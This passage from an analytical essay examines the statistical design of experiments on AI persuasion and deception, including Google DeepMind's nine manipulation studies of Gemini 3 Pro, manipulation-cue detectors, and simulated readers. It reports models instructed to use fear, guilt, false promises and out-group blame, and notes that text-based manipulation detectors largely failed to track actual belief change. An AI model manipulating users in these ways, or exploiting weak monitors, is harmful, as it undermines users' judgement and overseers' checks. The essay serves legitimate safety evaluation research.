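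The variance of wⱼ is B in the simplified formula. A model that includes pᵢ and hⱼ but not wⱼ allows some headlines to be more believable than others, but assumes that deception works equally well for all of them. If its effectiveness varies between headlines, the model's standard error for b will be too small.

Because Danry and colleagues had already clustered their standard errors, a mixed model would probably leave the main estimates about the same. It would also account for the small number of headlines. For false headlines, the p-value might rise from 0.003 to around 0.02, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

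More usefully, the mixed model estimates how much the effect varies between headlines, which the average alone can't show. If the extra effect of deceptive explanations on true headlines follows a bell curve with an average of 0.40 points and a standard deviation of 0.3, honest explanations would still move people further on about one true headline in ten. For false headlines, with an average of 0.29 and the same standard deviation, it would be about one in six. Fitting a mixed model to the ratings that Danry and colleagues published would not take much work.

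### How many readers to recruit

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% significance threshold.

The robbery experiment offers realistic numbers. People without an interview gave false answers 10.8% of the time, and people who answered the misleading survey did so 21.6% of the time. To detect this difference with a single yes-or-no item, each arm needs

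7.85 × (0.108 × 0.892 + 0.216 × 0.784) ÷ (0.216 − 0.108)² ≈ 179 people.

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a smaller effect takes many more people. A rise half as large, from 10.8% to 16.2%, would need about 625 people per arm.

Chan and colleagues had only 50 people per arm, but each answered five critical items. With k items, the number of people needed is multiplied by

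[1 + (k − 1) × ρ] ÷ k,

where ρ is the correlation between one person's answers to different items. If the answers are unrelated, five items reduce the requirement from 179 people to 36. With a correlation of 0.2 it is 65, and with 0.5 it is 108. Adding more items helps less and less. With a correlation of 0.2, even a hundred items could not reduce the number below 36.

The items are also a sample. Wells and Windschitl describe a hypothetical study in which misleading questions change people's memories of a drink can but not of an actor. The researcher concludes that people are easier to mislead about minor details, but may only have found that they are easier to mislead about that can than about that actor. An experiment on which kinds of falsehood people believe therefore needs several examples of each kind.

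Asking readers for a rating before they see the text can also reduce the number of readers needed. Suppose credences have a standard deviation of 25 points and the researchers want to detect an effect of 5 points. Without an early rating, they need about 390 readers per arm. If early and late ratings have a correlation of 0.7, including the early rating in the regression multiplies that 390 by 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, which gives about 200. Subtracting the early rating from the late one instead multiplies the 390 by 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6, which gives about 235. Subtracting is worse than having no early rating when the correlation is below 0.5, so the regression is safer. With either method, the early question may change how people read the text.

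Spearing and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 100 people in each group, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. That was a sensible number for testing whether the article had any effect, but too few for comparing the two remedies. The debunking group scored only about 0.12 standard deviations below the warning group, and detecting a difference that small would take roughly 1,100 people in each group.

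All of these calculations ignore the variance between texts. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, deal with power when both people and stimuli vary. The simplified formula gives a rough idea. Suppose that the average effect is 0.3 points, the effect varies between texts by 0.4 points, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. For 80% power, the experiment needs the following:

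| Texts | Ratings needed in total |
|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 15 | About 4,900 |
| 20 | About 1,150 |
| 28 | About 690 |
| 100 | About 400 |

Going from 15 texts to 28 saves more than 4,000 ratings, while going from 28 to 100 saves fewer than 300.

### The designs side by side

| Experiment | Texts or topics | Readers per arm | Critical items per reader | Source of the stimuli |
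|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues, headlines | 28 headlines, 20 per reader | 289 and 300 | About 10 headlines with wrong verdicts | GPT-3 explanations, filtered |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories (Studies 1 to 3) | One theory per participant | About 410 to 550 | 1 | Participants' own theories, live conversations |
| Bean and colleagues, medical advice | 10 scenarios, up to 2 per reader | About 325 | 2 questions per scenario | Scenarios revised by doctors, live conversations |
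| Chan and colleagues, robbery | 1 video | 50 | 5 | Researchers' misleading questions, some with GPT-4 replies |
| Spearing and colleagues, economics | 1 misleading article per experiment | About 100 | 7 statements | ChatGPT text, edited |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, summaries and chatbots | 3 articles, 1 per reader | 36 | 5 | GPT-4o with planted falsehoods |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, films | 6 questions | 3,132 people in five experiments | Up to 6 | Answers from Step 3.5 Flash |

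The number of readers in these studies is a poor guide to how widely their results apply. The film experiments had by far the most participants per question, but they are strong evidence only about the six questions they used and weaker evidence about wrong AI answers in general.

Two or three texts are only slightly better than one. Wells and Windschitl consider a study with two children and two adults. Even if there is no real difference between the age groups, there is a one in three chance that both children will seem more credible than both adults, or the reverse. Wells and Windschitl acknowledge that there is no clear rule for how many stimuli are enough. For a belief test, a small pilot with a dozen texts would give a rough estimate of B, which researchers could use to calculate how many texts they need.

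### Choosing the most convincing texts

Researchers often discard weak texts before an experiment. Danry and colleagues did so to test deceptive explanations at their best, and they point out that someone running a disinformation campaign would probably filter them too. This is a good reason to filter, but the results then apply to selected explanations, not to what the model usually writes.

They also argue that their filter has no selection bias because it is automatic. But an automatic rule can still favour one kind of text, and the researchers made some of the selection by hand.

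Selection can have a large effect. Suppose that a model's explanations raise belief by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The best of five random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so an experiment that used only the most persuasive of every five explanations would find an effect of

0.2 + 1.16 × 0.4 ≈ 0.66 points,

more than three times the ordinary average. The filter in the headline experiment probably did much less than this, because it did not rank explanations by how persuasive they were. In their second experiment, Spearing and colleagues selected for persuasiveness directly by using the 7 most persuasive of 20 arguments.

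Researchers should use a random sample of unfiltered answers to estimate how much a system misleads its ordinary users, and a filtered sample to estimate what a determined propagandist could achieve. They could test both, and should report how many texts they generated and how many they discarded. If they use a pilot to select the texts, they should measure the effect on new readers, because chance has usually inflated the score of the text that does best in a pilot.

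### Letting participants choose the topic

In the conspiracy study, each participant had a separate conversation about a theory they brought, so the number of texts grew with the number of participants. An ordinary standard error therefore includes chance variation in how the conversations went as well as in who took part. So does the 95% confidence interval for the 13.6-point rise in Study 1, which runs from 12.2 to 15.1 points.

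It doesn't fully allow for luck in the topics, because many people may choose the same one. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 participants write about the Kennedy assassination, 200 write about 9/11, and the other 500 each choose a different theory. The effective number of topics is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 ÷ (0.3² + 0.2² + 500 × 0.001²) ≈ 7.7

This sample supports conclusions about conspiracy theories in general only about as well as a sample of eight equally popular topics would. Costello and colleagues used a program to group similar theories and found effects in both directions across topics, although the effects varied in size. Their model of belief change had a random effect for each participant but not for each topic. Adding one for each topic would show how much the uncertainty grows.

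Participants also choose only theories they have heard of and find uncertain, so the results may not carry over to questions about medicine or the law. Everyone in Study 1 talked with the same model, which had the same instructions apart from the side it had to argue. To draw conclusions about AI systems in general, researchers would have to sample systems and instructions as well as topics, and even the four models in Study 4 are a small sample.

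## Testing one model on ten thousand people, and cheaper substitutes

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how it affects people on many subjects and in many places. Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure this for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, in nine studies with 10,101 people, covering three subjects in each of three countries. Compared with reading one-sided information cards, talking with the model changed people's views most on investments, less on public policy and least on health supplements. It had a smaller effect on what they did afterwards. The studies measured influence rather than false belief. Google had already released the next version when the full results came out.

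### How the nine studies worked

The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Everyone began by giving a rating from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, people rated their support for a proposal, such as high-speed rail in the UK or a national minimum wage in India. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they rated which of two supplements they preferred.

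The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups of roughly equal size. The control group turned over information cards that favoured one side. The other two groups had a conversation of at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For one of these groups, the instructions also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other, they gave only the goal and a ban on inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone. Everyone then gave a second rating.

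People who started on the side opposite the promoted one counted as changed if they crossed the midpoint, 50. People who started at 50, or already leaned towards the promoted side, counted as changed if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Like the cut-offs in earlier experiments, these can miss large shifts and count tiny ones.

Participants also had two chances to act on their final view. In one, they could sign a petition or ask to talk to an adviser, at no cost. The other involved money. In the UK, people in the policy study could donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group, and people in the finance study could keep an extra £1 or invest it. In the health study, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. People thought they were risking real money, but the campaign groups, funds and supplements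 did not exist.

### Beliefs changed more than behaviour

These percentages come from the published counts and combine the three countries:

| Outcome | Cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
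| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for advice | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for advice | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, the model told to manipulate raised the share of people who switched sides by 30 percentage points, but raised the share who invested their bonus by only 10. In policy, it raised the share who switched by 18 points and the share who signed by 7. Donations rose slightly, but not significantly. In the health studies, it had no significant effect on any action.

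Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which can sound larger than they are. Among people who could strengthen their view in finance, 316 did so and 328 did not after talking with the model told to manipulate. In the control arm, 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is

(316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) ≈ 4.8,

but the share of people who strengthened their view was only about 2.9 times as high (49% compared with 17%).

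It makes sense that actions changed less, because giving away money is a bigger step than moving a slider, but the money tasks were also poor measures of persuasion. In finance and health, people acted on whichever option they finally chose, even if the model had argued against it. Suppose 10 people in 100 pay for a supplement in both groups, and 5 of them buy the promoted one in the control group, compared with 9 in the group that talked to the model. The study would record 10% for both groups, even though the model had nearly doubled sales of the supplement it promoted. Researchers could avoid this by counting only purchases of the promoted option.

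The investment was also a good bet for people who doubted their own strategy. The extra £1 could double, stay the same or halve. If p is the chance that it doubles and 1 − p the chance that it halves, investing pays on average when

p × £1 > (1 − p) × £0.50, so when p is above one third.

Someone could therefore sensibly invest while believing a loss was more likely than a gain. That may be why more than half of the control arm invested.

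The petition had a different problem. The petition always matched the participant's final view, but Akbulut and colleagues define the outcome as signing a petition that supports the model's goal. If they counted only those signatures, some of the rise just reflects the change in belief, because more people ended up on the model's side.

### Why health looked safest

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a Google DeepMind summary of the research, reports that the model was least effective at manipulating people on health. This is true when the model is compared with the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive. They included invented reviews of the supplements, one of them from a supposed user who was "out cold in 15 minutes". Among people who could strengthen their view, 58% did so after reading the health cards, compared with 17% after reading the finance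 cards.

After talking with the model told to manipulate, 59% of people strengthened their view in health and 49% did in finance. By this measure, people moved further towards the assigned side in health, where the model looks weak only because the cards worked almost as well. The studies had no group that gave two ratings without reading anything in between, so they can't show how much the cards or the model alone changed people's views.

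The model may also have performed worse on health. Participants who talked with the version given only a goal rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. They also found it more repetitive on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which would make the conversation dull. This could explain why the version given only a goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did.

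### Differences between countries

For all 12 combinations of subject and outcome, results differed significantly between at least two countries. India differed most often, in 22 of its 24 comparisons with the UK and the US. Indian participants were more likely than the others to sign petitions, ask for health advice and give up money in the policy and health studies, but fewer of them strengthened their views. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate. Akbulut and colleagues write that 9 of 14 comparisons between the UK and the US were not significant, but their table has only 12 such comparisons, of which 7 were not significant.

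They conclude that results from one country may not apply in another. That is probably right, but these tests are weak evidence for it because they pool the people who talked with the model and the people who read cards. If 50% of Indian participants signed a petition after reading cards and 60% after talking with the model, while the UK figures were 20% and 30%, Indian participants would sign far more often, but the model would add 10 percentage points in both countries. To find out whether the model is more persuasive in one country, researchers have to compare how much it adds over the cards in each.

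Indian participants considered farm subsidies and the legal status of gig workers, while British participants considered high-speed rail and tax on private schools. The policy bonus was ₹180 in India and £3 in the UK. A difference between the two samples could therefore come from the topics or the payments as well as the people.

### Manipulative wording and its success

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the model used manipulative cues. Another language model checked the first model's messages in the policy studies for eight such cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, and blaming an out-group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of messages when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they gave only a goal. But the shares of people who switched sides under the two sets of instructions, 49% and 46%, did not differ significantly.

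Telling the model to manipulate did make a significant difference in health and finance. In health, 55% of people switched sides, compared with 41% when the model had only a goal. In finance, more people's views grew stronger. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell whether the cues caused these differences.

Results for single cues were also mixed. People moved less towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. The model may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that fear backfires. Randomly assigning a tactic to each conversation would settle the question.

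The cue counts are uncertain because the judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. Experts and ordinary people also disagreed about those difficult cases, so the errors partly depend on how the cues are defined. Random errors in the counts would make any link between cues and success look weaker than it is.

Even so, other evidence suggests the wording of a conversation is a poor guide to its effect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the UK and the US ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as investing or loneliness. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, such as selling something or making the person depend on it. Before and after the conversation, people rated a related belief from 0 to 100. The researchers scored the transcripts with prompts from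 four earlier systems for detecting manipulation or persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no relationship with how far beliefs moved. The exception was a simple rating of overall persuasiveness, which had a correlation of 0.14 with belief change and explained about 2% of the variation in it.

A developer who judged models only by their text could therefore rank them wrongly. A model that calmly lists many selectively chosen facts may persuade more people than one that tries to frighten them. Counting cues is still worthwhile, because attempts to bypass someone's judgement can be wrong even when they fail.

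### When persuasion is not a false belief

As in the economics experiment, someone who moves towards the promoted side may not believe anything false as a result. The health choices, for example, depended partly on what people wanted. One sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and had few side effects. A person who hates lying awake could prefer the fast tablet even if everything the AI said was accurate.

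The researchers wrote the description of each tablet, so the studies could easily have included a real belief test. After the conversation, they could have asked how many in 100 users of the fast tablet feel groggy the next morning, where the right answer is 30. Suppose 55 people in 100 switch to the fast tablet, and 15 of them think grogginess is rare. The model may have misled those 15, although the researchers would need the control arm's answers to check. The other 40 may have decided that a groggy morning was worth it.

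### The price of asking people

Spearing and colleagues paid each participant £1.50 for a study that took 8 to 10 minutes. At that rate, testing one article on 1,200 readers costs

1,200 × £1.50 = £1,800,

before the recruitment platform's fees. The total grows quickly if a developer wants a separate result for every model, topic and language. With four models, ten topics and five languages, there are 200 combinations:

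200 × £1,800 = £360,000.

Paying everyone the same amount again for a test a week later would double this to £720,000. The study would also need 240,000 participants, which may be a bigger obstacle than the money, especially in languages that few people on recruitment platforms speak. Live conversations take longer than reading, so they would cost more.

Most of these combinations are unnecessary if the developer only wants an average for each model in each language. The same 1,200 readers can be spread over all ten topics, which reduces the cost to 20 × £1,800 = £36,000. This also samples more texts, but makes the result for each topic less precise. Developers can save more by using the same topics and probes for every model, because the control arm doesn't talk with the model and its earlier results can be reused for several releases. A small new control group can check that opinions haven't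 changed.

Sums like these are small for a company that trains leading AI models. Even at £5 each, the 10,101 participants in the DeepMind studies would have cost about £50,000. Time is a more serious constraint, because researchers have to write materials, adapt them for each country, get ethical approval and analyse the results.

### Keeping up with new models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published when the model was released, describes a smaller test with 610 participants in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a model told to persuade them and the other 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not change beliefs or behaviour significantly more.

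That test could easily have missed a real increase. If half of the 421 people talked with each model, the difference had to be at least about 14 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being significant. Each belief outcome covers only about half of the participants, which raises that minimum to about 19 points. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the newer model was no more persuasive.

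The full results of the nine studies came out in March 2026, a month after Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) introduced the next version. The new model's manipulation result was a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 compared with people who did not use AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The card doesn't give the number of participants or the percentages behind the ratio, and chance tends to inflate a maximum.

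New versions then followed quickly. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, lists Gemini 3.6 Flash among Google's latest model cards on 7 August and shows that Gemini 3.8 Flash was added on 3 September, less than four weeks later. A test with a one-week follow-up could fit between those dates, but a programme like the nine studies probably could not.

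Google DeepMind deals with this by testing at regular intervals and after large jumps in ability. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level. This is a reasonable way to avoid testing every minor release, but it works only if manipulative ability grows slowly and the tests are large enough to detect that growth.

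Some companies now regularly cover manipulation in their safety documents. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists it as a form of misuse alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on it. Other developers could run the DeepMind test on their own models, because Google has released all the materials. If they all used the same topics and control cards, their results would be comparable, unlike odds ratios from different studies.

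A much cheaper test checks whether a model agrees to persuade people. Kowal, Timm and colleagues found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade users on topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. There is no need to test how persuasive a model's answer would be if the model reliably refuses to give one, but this test can't show whether anyone would believe the answer of a model that complies.

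### Simulated readers

Developers could avoid recruiting people by having language models play the readers. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. In their study, 391 people in the UK rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements about universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, the participants read three Reddit comments, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then played each participant, using the person's first rating, demographic details and answers to personality questions.

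On average, five of the six models had no significant lean in either direction. But the predictions for individuals were wrong by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on the five-point scale, and errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Differences for particular topics and sets of comments also disappeared in the overall average. This is a serious problem for testing AI answers, because a developer wants to know which texts mislead people.

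All six models made three systematic errors. They gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. They changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, which can hide a minority of readers whose beliefs change a lot. They also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing, partly because people disagreed on that far more than the models did.

The models also needed people's real starting views. When they had to invent these from demographic and personality details, they failed to predict the later ratings. Researchers would therefore have to survey people before simulating them, although one rating is much cheaper to collect than a whole experiment. The tested models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the stronger models now available might do better. But newer and more capable models in the study did not always have smaller errors,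 so researchers should check each one.

Shen and colleagues gave four models an easier task. Each model read a real participant's conversation and first rating, then predicted the second rating. The predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, much better than the manipulation detectors achieved. But the predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average. People's ratings moved by just under 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have done about as well as most of the models.

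Researchers could also combine such predictions with a smaller number of human ratings and correct for the average error. With a correlation of 0.46, even unlimited predictions would reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most 0.46², or about 21%. The predictions also relied on real conversations, so people still had to take part.

Simulating the conversation causes further errors, because the model being tested responds to what the other side writes. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in more messages when they replaced participants with language models. The share rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it had only a goal. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients also did not reliably predict how real people did.

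### Screening texts before a human test

A simulation can still help researchers decide what to test first. Suppose a developer has 200 AI answers to medical questions, and testing each on 100 people costs £150. Testing them all would cost £30,000. The developer could instead have a language model list the false conclusions a reader might draw from each answer, then test only the 40 answers that look most misleading, for £6,000.

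The developer should also test a random 20 of the other 160 answers, for another £3,000. If those 20 leave people with as many false beliefs per answer as the 40 chosen ones, the screening isn't working. This check is essential because simulated readers can miss falsehoods that people would believe. A language model has far more factual information than most readers, so it may reject the claim that Darwin sailed on the *Endeavour*, which a person might accept. It may also share a mistake with the model that wrote the answer.

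Researchers can also use simulated readers to try out probes. If a model that has read only the honest version of a text agrees with a critical item, the item's wording may be ambiguous, and researchers can fix it before paying participants.

These substitutes can't replace people when the size of the effect matters, such as when deciding whether to release a model or comparing two models with similar results. They are also untested in delayed memory tests, where the result depends on what people forget. For a new language or country, researchers would first need human results from that population to check whether the simulation works there.
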